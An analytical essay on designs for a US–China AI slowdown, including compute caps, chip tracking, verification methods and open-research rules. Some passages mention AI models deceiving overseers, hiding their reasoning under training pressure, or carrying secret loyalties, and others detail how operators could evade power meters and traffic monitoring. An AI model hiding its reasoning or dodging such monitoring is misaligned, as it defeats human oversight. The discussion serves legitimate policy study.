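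Davidson raised this problem in comments on a draft, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists his criticism among the constructive ones. The proposed remedy is to destroy the new data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would do it. Plan A defends growth in compute only as part of a deal that can be reversed in this way, so anyone who shares his doubt has good reason to want fewer chips.

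### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, there would be no large new stockpile of chips to speed up the race.

Davidson admits that this approach has large drawbacks. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would not have enough computing power to run enormous models that reason in readable text, and would have to turn to smaller, more efficient models, possibly ones that reason in neuralese. He replies that somebody will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and that the less capable but easy-to-align AIs available at the start could help. Another drawback is that software leaks to covert projects. To limit this, he suggests better security, a strong preference for algorithms that work only with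 a great deal of compute, and software matched so closely to the chips in legal data centres that it would run very inefficiently on any others.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. His argument for letting software advance first is that governments will learn more over time, and a freeze on hardware is easier to undo than a build-out. Governments that freeze hardware and then find they cannot make neuralese safe can still build more data centres, although that takes a while. If they build the data centres first and then find they cannot reliably detect cheating, they must destroy hugely valuable property, which few governments would want to do.

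This argument leaves out that software progress is even harder to undo. According to the scenario, a new paradigm, once discovered, would go straight to any covert projects. A government can destroy the chips in a data centre, but it cannot remove an algorithm from the people who already know it. Davidson's choice therefore keeps options open on hardware but not on algorithmic knowledge. It is the better choice if the agreement is more likely to fail through open breakdown than through secret cheating. One co-author's estimates meet that condition, at about 50% for breakdown and 20% for cheating over ten years.

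Davidson's design would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could check fairly easily that nobody was building a chip factory, but all the progress would come from software, and governments would still have to control its pace. A commenter at Forethought thinks this makes the approach meaningfully worse than Plan A. Somebody might discover a system that learns from far fewer examples, and Washington and Beijing would then have to settle which research was acceptable, perhaps through political pressure. If the Indian chatbot story is at all realistic, it would be a bigger problem for Davidson's design than for Plan A.

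### Keeping chips scarce

A staff member at Lightcone, whose team worked on the scenario, proposed another design, "Plan A*", in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement. It keeps much of Plan A but tightly restricts the supply of chips and does not try to stop algorithmic progress. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The proposer thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Regulators would count chips, which come from a small number of factories, and would not have to judge research papers.

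Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give some support to the idea that scarce compute also slows algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they model the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, METR's measure, as the product of training compute and algorithms, with spending on compute also improving the algorithms. Since task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in one must be proportional to growth in the other. If compute grew at a quarter of its present exponential rate, or about 27% a year instead of 160%, progress that would have taken five years would then take twenty.

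But the model assumes that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. In the model, better algorithms come from spending more on compute. That might stop being true once AI systems do the research and each improvement produces better researchers, which is the situation the slowdown is meant for. The figure of 15 to 30 years is therefore much more plausible if the restrictions start well before automation than if they start afterwards.

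One commenter in the discussion ranked Plan A* among about five plans that can compete with the scenario's version. But the scenario's arguments for more compute still count against Plan A*, because companies would have less compute for the safety tax and a hidden stock of chips would remain a larger share of the total.

The same concern came up over a more drastic proposal, to destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Its proposer expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a failed agreement. One Plan A author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. He thought such a project would gain little advantage in a world full of legal AI, but in a world without much compute it might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and come within a few years of automating AI research.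 The proposer answered that governments willing to blow up their own factories would be too frightened of AI to attempt such a project, and would bomb anyone who did.

### Capping gigawatts

The simplest design limits the electrical capacity of new data centres. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes this in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. He argues that AI cannot improve itself much without massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would significantly delay self-improvement. Other countries could join and would be allowed to build more capacity to serve their own populations.

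Wenger models the measurement of computing power on nuclear inspections. Each country would declare its large data centres, which are visible to satellites, give off unmistakable heat and use huge amounts of power. Inspectors would account for processors and memory chips, as they now do for nuclear material, and could visit declared sites at short notice. These measures would be easier to agree on than a definition of dangerous research.

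A gigawatt measures electricity, though, and the AI capability it supports keeps changing. If new chips did 40% more work per watt each year, the same number of gigawatts would supply about 29 times as much compute after ten years, provided companies replaced their old chips. Software improves as well. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap on compute capacity would not have limited the remaining factor of about 1.8.

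Companies could also shift compute they already had to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that even if a laboratory's total compute grew more slowly, it could keep making its training runs five times bigger each year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share. The largest runs would then be 5 to 25 times bigger even if everyone obeyed the cap. And if other countries had more generous limits, American and Chinese companies could rent capacity there.

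Timing matters more for a limit on new data centres than for the other designs, because it leaves existing data centres alone. *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, cites an AI Futures Project projection of 300 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. A cap agreed in 2030 would let companies keep all of that compute. Wenger's premise that self-improvement needs massive new capacity is doubtful. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though the company's compute was still growing.

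The main Plan A argument against such caps is that they would restrict safety research along with work on more capable models. The co-author who rated harsh compute caps far below Plan A assumed that the caps would not exempt safety research. A gigawatt cap could still be a useful first step, since governments could agree on it while negotiating something better.

### An algorithm that needs few chips

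All these designs work only if dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. One commenter on the announcement thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that Plan A's open research would spread it. The commenter cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks the decisive ideas will come from people playing with small models and publishing the results. Byrnes expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build a superintelligence, and inspecting large data centres would achieve very little.

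A commenter below Mowshowitz's introduction to Plan A defends the plan by arguing that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. In the same discussion, a covert project is estimated to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, so it would need a thirtyfold gain in efficiency just to match them. Another commenter on the announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make that progress of little use to a small project.

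The historical record is reassuring about any single year, but less so about the 2030s. The defender says they would worry more if Plan A led to more effort on finding new designs than there would be without it, which it might. From the mid-2030s, a vast number of expert-level AIs would be working on alignment, with algorithmic progress as a by-product, and everyone could read their findings. A breakthrough would also do more damage under Plan A than under a cap on chips, because anyone who broke the rules in a legal data centre could run it on far more compute.

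| Design | What it limits | How governments measure it | How it could fail | Response from Plan A's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Algorithms and overall capability; compute grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Open research, capability tests, monitored data centres | Small improvements slip past regulators; collapse leads to a much faster race | Destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down |
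| Davidson's software-first design | New data centres and chip factories, plus the pace of software | Inspection of construction sites; review of research | Methods leak to covert projects; less compute for the safety tax | Nobody can take back a leaked algorithm |
| Plan A* | Supply of chips | Counts of chips leaving the factories | AI researchers improve algorithms despite scarce compute | More compute pays for safety and makes hidden chips matter less |
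| Gigawatt cap | Electrical capacity of new data centres | Satellites, power and heat, chip accounts, site visits | More efficient chips; existing compute moves to training | Crude caps hold back safety research too |

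## Verifying where the chips are and what they run

All four designs require both governments to know where the world's AI chips are. A cap on chips or gigawatts needs little more than that. Plan A also limits what companies do with their chips, so inspectors would have to know what a rival's data centres were running.

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the governments would first take joint control of new chips, then trace the ones already sold, and then move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. The arrangement is supposed to hold up even if each country assumes the other is trying as hard as it can to cheat.

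### New chips

Governments can start at the factories because there are few of them. Alexander says that Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China manufacture them. The two governments would tell these companies to ship only to licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they did.

The companies that supply the factories are just as concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This gives inspectors several places to count. If a factory reported a million finished chips but had received enough memory for 1.2 million, it would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could follow each chip through testing and packaging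 to the data centre that installs it. If inspectors lost confidence in the count, governments could halt production.

Existing export controls have a less encouraging record. Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips, according to *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026). They have also rented American chips in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close that route by requiring licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies (*Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, Inquisitr, 2026). A joint system would have the advantage that both governments would want an accurate count, at least of the other side's chips. But because chips can be smuggled, sales records would not be enough to establish where they ended up.

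American inspectors would also need access to SMIC, since Chinese-made chips do not appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, but even then a hidden factory would be easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to matter.

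### Chips already sold

To trace existing chips, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that governments require the leading suppliers to hand over their production and sales records. Governments would compare the totals with the chips at declared projects, and inspectors would then use satellite images and electricity data to look for the missing chips.

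Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using only public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm.

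Governments could demand records that researchers cannot get. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Both figures are guesses, because nobody has attempted such a search.

Searching for data centre buildings works well only for large ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings and don't use an unusual amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 threshold rests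 on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were, they think inspectors could not fully rule out even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Six of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a site it finds suspicious. These visits can settle some doubts, but only if something has already drawn attention to the site.

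### How complete the count must be

Suppose that inspectors want to rule out a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what a Chinese covert project might gather, before allowing for the chance of detection, according to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. If 1.5 million is 0.5% of the world's stock, the whole stock is

1.5 million ÷ 0.005 = 300 million

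and inspectors have to account for 99.5% of it. If the stock then grows a hundredfold, to 30 billion, the same 1.5 million is only 0.005% of the total, and inspectors have to account for 99.995%.

Even the lower standard is hard to meet. If inspectors traced 98.5% of 300 million chips, 4.5 million would be missing, three times the number they wanted to rule out. Most of those might have burned out, been scrapped or been recorded wrongly, but inspectors could not tell from the total which ones a government had hidden.

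Meeting the higher standard depends mostly on the factories, because 29.7 billion of the 30 billion chips would be new. If one new chip in a thousand went missing, the total missing would be about 30 million, or twenty times the target. In the long run, a small, steady leak from production would therefore be a bigger problem than a government hiding every chip it could before signing.

Whether inspectors need the higher standard depends on what makes hidden chips dangerous. Plan A gives weight to a covert project's share of the world's compute, and if that share is what matters, 99.5% might still be good enough. But if 1.5 million chips are enough to build something catastrophic, they are dangerous even when there are 30 billion others. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a covert project needed, so inspectors could need a stricter standard even if the world's stock of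 chips stopped growing.

### Declared data centres

Once inspectors have found the chips, the owners would move them to declared data centres. This would leave fewer doors to guard and fewer cables to watch. It would also give the governments a crude fallback, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that if inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator should switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. They think this would work even if every subtler method failed. Only one of the eight proposals they compare explicitly requires companies to concentrate their chips.

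Several readers objected that tracking every AI chip would amount to a "global panopticon", a comparison that Alexander rejects in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Most proposals cover specialised chips in data centres and exclude home computers. This makes them much less intrusive, but somebody might be able to break an agreement using consumer graphics cards, a question that Koopmanschap and Barten set aside.

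Inspectors would also want to know that a registered chip had stayed where it was. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check this remotely. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

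½ × 10 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

An operator can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026). Inspectors would need servers close to every declared site. They would also need to know that the right chip answered, for which the same paper uses the pattern of tiny delays inside each chip as a fingerprint.

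Chip makers could add location checks to existing chips by updating their firmware, the chips' built-in software. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. These checks show only a chip's rough position, so somebody has to look inside the data centre to learn what the chip is doing.

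### Inspectors inside the companies

The simplest way to see what happens inside an AI company is to send inspectors. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, call their version whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside the staff of each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the staff's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI companies already keep most of these records, and many also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI systems read the material and flag anything suspicious.

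Choussat and Khoja think this would make a forbidden training run about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether they were capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and check that agents did not start training runs on their own. The precedent is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads for more than two decades.

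AI experiments are harder to count than warheads because an inspector can see a warhead directly, but would learn about experiments mostly from records produced by the company's own software. A government working with its companies might falsify those records. Keeping the false version consistent across messages, code, chip use and the accounts of hundreds of employees would be difficult, but other governments would still want some evidence that did not come from the company.

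Cameras and guards can provide some of this verification. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to invite corrections, lists what they would have to watch continuously: who enters the data centre, which machines those people touch, the cables, and the perimeter. Sensors would also run continuously to detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out. Inspectors would periodically open a random sample of the equipment to check that nobody had altered it.

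Guards and cameras require no new technology, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Getting permission to use these measures is difficult because an inspector with enough access to catch cheating can usually also steal secrets.

### Proof without disclosure

Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and governments can bribe insiders or hack the companies' networks. Their argument would be even stronger under Plan A, whose research transparency would leave mainly model weights, customers' conversations and any military work to protect. But the more valuable a government believes its weights are, the less it will want foreign inspectors to have access to its companies' systems.

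Cryptography can get around part of the problem. As Lawfare explains, a country can run an agreed program on its private data and share the result, and another country can confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove such things to outsiders without revealing anything about a model's weights. The system overview takes a more cautious position and treats purely mathematical proofs as a replacement for other methods if and when they mature. Until then, the draft relies on recording everything, revealing almost none of it, and checking a random sample in a sealed room.

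The recording uses hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Any change to a file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An operator who hands over a hash is therefore committed to the file's contents without revealing them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would do this for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Network taps on every cable to the outside world would copy the traffic, calculate hashes and send only the hashes to the inspecting country, while the operator stored the traffic. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to put the matching data into a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute false data, because its hash would not match.

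Random checks catch widespread cheating surprisingly cheaply. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 0.1% of the records, regardless of the total number of records. If the operator had falsified only 0.01%, the chance would fall to about 27%, and inspectors would need ten times as many checks to get back to 96%.

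Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the device. Cankaya and colleagues address this with glass splitters that divide the light in a fibre, so the operator can see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The device also rewrites parts of the messages and evens out their timing, because an operator could otherwise use either to smuggle out information.

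The taps would make it very hard to send the results of undeclared work out of the building by cable, but they would not stop the work itself. Someone could still run a secret experiment and carry the results out in their memory or on a hidden drive, so the guards would still matter. Cankaya and colleagues mention additional taps between the chips, which could record the computation directly, but leave those for later work. So far they have published a design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, with comparatively little extra for parts.

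### Running the work again

A record of traffic is much more useful if inspectors can check that the declared work produced it. A computer in the secure facility would rerun the declared model on a sampled request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. If the company had secretly used another model, the answers would usually differ. To check training, inspectors could rerun a short stretch between two saved versions of a model and see whether they arrived at the second version. They could also add up how much chip time the declared work should have taken and ask how the remaining time was used.

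Even if the operator is honest, the answers will not always match exactly, because small rounding differences between computers can change what a model writes. Inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance, and an operator could try to hide something within it.

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot version on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method of comparing outputs that allows for such small differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the rig but gives no results from it. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a separate testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. This matters because a demonstration by a system's own builders would not show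 how well it withstands a government trying to defeat it.

When a check fails, inspectors have to work out why. A mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. The system overview warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation, but that a government would be less deterred from cheating if it could blame malfunctions. The draft proposes extensive testing to learn what ordinary errors look like. It also proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, for the operator to disclose more and more until both sides know whether a mismatch was an accident.

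The system does not have to catch every violation. It only has to make cheating a bad bet, which it does if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If the penalty for being caught were ten times what a government could gain by cheating, a chance of detection above 10% should deter cheating. That detection rate is much easier to achieve than perfect security, and repeated cheating would be riskier still, because a single detection could expose it. But this reasoning fails if cheating could lead to superintelligence. A government that expected to win permanent dominance might accept almost any risk, and by the time others caught it, they might no longer be able to impose the penalty.

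### Power, memory and counters on the chip

Inspectors can measure power use from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most direct test. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 hosted by Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a finished model, or trained one. A detection program learned the current patterns of the permitted activities, idling and running a finished model, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

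Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training. They identified it with 97–98% accuracy, but caught less than half of it under some disguises that were missing from their examples. Kimpson's approach avoids that weakness because a disguise has to look like the declared work, not just unlike training.

However, the test used one chip running a small model, and no operator adjusted the disguise in response to the detector. False alarms could also become a problem at scale. The test produced one in 8.8 hours, which would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. A single alarm is far too little to establish a rate, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower before people could investigate each one.

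The method also needs recordings that cover all of the chip's permitted activity and nothing else. When Kimpson left out idling, the detector raised almost constant alarms while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But when the recordings included some training, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the chip closely during recording.

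Power readings reveal much less about the amount of computation than about its type. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out if the operator scheduled all its work to evade the meter. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, this was 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, so the reading ruled out nothing useful. One schedule they designed hid at least 41%. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9% in the most favourable case.

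Even 5.9% of a country's capacity can be a lot. If China owned a tenth of a world stock of 300 million H100-equivalents, 5.9% of its chips would be about 1.8 million, more than the hidden stock in the accounting example. A government might then do better to cheat inside its declared data centres than to hide chips elsewhere. But the government would have to divide the work among many sites and get past the taps and guards at each one, so power measurement could still be valuable as one check among several, though it could not verify an agreement on its own.

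Memory checks are meant to detect undeclared models on a chip. Inspectors can fill the chip's memory with random numbers and demand quick answers to questions about them. If an undeclared model were still there, the chip would not have room for all the numbers and would get some answers wrong. The check shows only what the memory holds at that moment, so inspectors would have to repeat it or run it between jobs. Amodo is working on memory wipes but has not reported how well they perform.

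The chips could also be used to monitor their own activity. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals to adapt them for monitoring. A more ambitious design would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and count the FLOP. This would be more precise than any outside measurement, but each government would have to trust a counter on the other country's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to detect tampering during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design therefore avoids using any processor that both sides must trust.

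### Interviews and whistleblowers

Machines can show what a chip did, but inspectors need people to tell them what it was for or that an undeclared building exists. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors question employees about their work, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections, alongside software and hardware, among the main ways to verify developers' claims. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such protections.

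A large secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. They could do so whatever the size or type of the chips, although a smaller project would have fewer people who could talk. But witnesses would need protection from the state running the project. A promise of asylum abroad would help those who could get out, but not necessarily their families.

### How soon and at what cost

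| Method | What it can show | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Who enters, what staff work on, whether equipment is intact | Usable now, given access |
| Location checks | That a chip is within some distance of a server | Possible through a firmware update |
| Network taps | That no undeclared results left by cable | Published design |
| Recomputation | That the declared model produced the recorded output | Pilot under construction |
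| Current measurement | That a chip has switched to another kind of work | Tested on one chip |
| Memory checks | That a chip holds nothing undeclared at that moment | In development |
| Counters on the chip | How much computation a chip has done | Counters exist, but the two sides may not trust them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purposes, and projects that nobody declared | Usable now, where witnesses are safe |

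Choussat and Khoja think governments could begin with inspectors, who could sustain the slowdown alone for many years while governments develop the rest. Alexander's estimate of one to two years is for the AI Futures Project's fuller system of monitoring equipment. He recently recommended grants to organisations building that equipment, so he is not neutral, but he has reason to know how far they have got. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford research group, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concluded that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, but that others would take major investment.

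These estimates differ partly because they concern different rules. Inspectors with access to a company's records could probably detect a huge forbidden training run today. The system overview focuses on finer rules, such as a ban on models that reason in neuralese or on certain uses of a permitted model, and argues that totals of FLOP or the split between training and other work give too little evidence of compliance with them. Plan A has many such rules and a simple cap on chips has few, which gives the cap an advantage if governments have to act before the equipment is ready.

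The same author sets a target for the cost of monitoring rather than estimating it. Monitoring should add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%, or politicians and companies will not accept it. For chips and equipment worth $50 billion, that means less than $5 billion, and ideally less than $500 million. The author also wants governments to be able to install the system within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already make, because designing trustworthy new chips would take years. Nobody has built a complete system at that scale, so nobody knows whether these targets are realistic. But even the upper limit looks affordable compared with the value of a large data centre, if the alternative is no agreement.

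The two countries would also have to trust the equipment, which is easier if they develop it together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, take up this problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. They draw on earlier cooperation between countries and ask how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they see as complementary. They find that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing, as well as talks with governments and companies.

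That conclusion is more modest than Choussat and Khoja's and fits the state of the prototypes better. Chinese and Western researchers also agreed on it in public, which is significant. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### What inspectors could not decide

Even if every method worked and inspectors knew that a company had trained a certain model on certain data, using the code it had declared, they might still disagree about whether the agreement allowed it. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model more useful. An experiment on how models deceive their overseers might teach researchers to prevent deception or teach a model to deceive better, and inspectors would see the same code and chips whatever the researchers intended.

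Interviews would help a little, but researchers often do not know in advance what an experiment will lead to. Many would also sincerely describe the same work as both safety and capability research. Governments might interpret ambiguous results in whatever way suited them. An American inspector, for example, has more reason to see a forbidden advance in a Chinese experiment than in an American one.

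One solution is to judge experiments by their effects. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors measure how much more capable and efficient a model has become after additional training, and block its release if the gain is too large. They would still let companies train models to resist misuse and behave well. This approach would avoid arguments about motives, but the two governments would have to agree on the test. It would sometimes stop good safety work because that work made a model more capable. It would also miss an experiment that didn't improve the model but gave the researchers an idea for the next one.

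## Open research and the choice of what to prohibit

A test of how much a model has improved can help inspectors enforce a rule, but governments first need a way to choose the rules. Researchers keep inventing methods, so a treaty could not list all the dangerous ones years in advance. Under Plan A, companies would publish nearly all AI research, anyone could debate it, and governments would ban dangerous methods case by case.

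### What the public could see

The scenario's supplement on openness, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, distinguishes data centres that run finished models for customers from those where companies do research and train new models. Total research transparency applies to the research centres. Companies would still own and operate these centres, several to a campus, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its activities.

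The logs would go into three databases. The first would hold what has to stay secret: model weights, the numbers a model produces internally while it runs, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody could look at these directly, not even the company's own researchers. The second would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AIs write out as they work. People outside the campus could not browse it but could ask for anything in it. The third, open to everyone, would record whatever went in or out.

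Outgoing traffic would be limited to about one megabyte per second, with the capacity sold at auction. That is about 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and descriptions of new methods, so almost all algorithms would become public immediately. It is far too little for everything that millions of AIs might write, but outsiders could have an AI read the internal logs and send out a short report.

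The limit is there to stop anyone from smuggling out model weights, but it would not be enough without close inspection of the traffic. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Using the whole connection, a thief could send that out in

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

Alexander's claim that such a theft would take decades is therefore true only if the models are much larger or the thief can use only a tiny part of the connection. The second condition is plausible, because everyone could read the traffic. If a thief could hide stolen data in just 0.1% of the traffic, the theft would take about 32 years.

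Outsiders could also do their own research. Anyone could buy compute in a research centre, and would have the same access as the company's staff to run experiments on half-trained models and watch training as it happened. The authors expect this to add many alignment researchers, since most people with the right skills now work outside the leading companies and cannot study the newest models.

### Why the authors want so much openness

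Plan A identifies bad decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying way it could fail. Officials would have to decide how capable models may become, which algorithms to allow, and whether a line of safety research justifies the extra capability it brings. The only outside experts with the latest information work for the companies that the officials would be regulating. Officials could share the information with academics and rival companies, and companies would readily point out a competitor's recklessness, but they would all still be biased against industry-wide rules. If the information were public, anyone could check the reasoning behind a rule, and judges could more easily tell whether a regulator was treating a company unfairly.

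The best evidence for this argument comes from a METR evaluator who has tried to assess AI companies without such openness. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, the evaluator describes how METR gathered information for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said no), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact what they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. When they could finally talk to more of their peers, considerations came up that they had missed.

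A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Auditors with full access and a duty of confidentiality could see the missing information, so the story does not prove that everything has to be public. But they could not discuss their findings with outside experts, and METR's new ideas came from such discussions.

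Openness would also make vague rules easier to enforce. Many companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. Several have applied some of this pressure by accident. Nobody has defined "too much", but if outsiders could see the training, they could object when a company ignored the spirit of the rule.

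The second argument for publishing algorithms is that it would help spread AI among many companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten companies in one country would not be enough, because its government could nationalise them and leave one man in control. He also worries about secret loyalties, such as a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes its maker's favourite candidate. If every step of training were public, it would be very hard for a company to give a model such a loyalty without anyone noticing.

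However, this protection depends on the governments that run the system. The plan acknowledges that Washington and Beijing could agree to keep secrets from everyone else. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, thinks they would. The commenter argues that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves the power with those carrying it out, who would rationally choose it. Kokotajlo replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying openness would prevent the abuse.

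Openness would also weaken the incentive to race, for example towards neuralese. Each company currently has a reason to investigate neuralese in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and it would have little to gain from making one itself. If only auditors could see the research, a company might get a lasting advantage from neuralese, and so would have a motive to convince the auditors that neuralese was safe.

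The effect is probably modest, as Dean has conceded. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement says companies might turn to research that others can't use, such as work that needs private data or special hardware. They would also argue about what counts as research. AI Futures Project replied that weaker incentives to improve algorithms are "a feature, not a bug". But a good part of the training data would stay secret under its plan, so companies might compete over data instead, which outsiders would find harder to monitor.

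### Two more closed options

The authors also describe two arrangements that would keep more of the research secret. Under one of them, filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded area with the computers and American and Chinese auditors. Finished models could leave for the data centres that serve customers, and reports could leave once both sides had approved them and removed sensitive details. The authors expect most leaks to come from researchers going in and out, because people can memorise algorithms.

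Algorithmic security would close that gap by keeping the researchers and auditors inside, with almost no communication to the outside. Even an ordinary report could hide a copy of a model's weights, so one co-author imagines a periodic one-bit signal, meaning yes or no. Governments would have to trust the auditors almost completely. The public could still use the finished models but could not judge the case for their safety.

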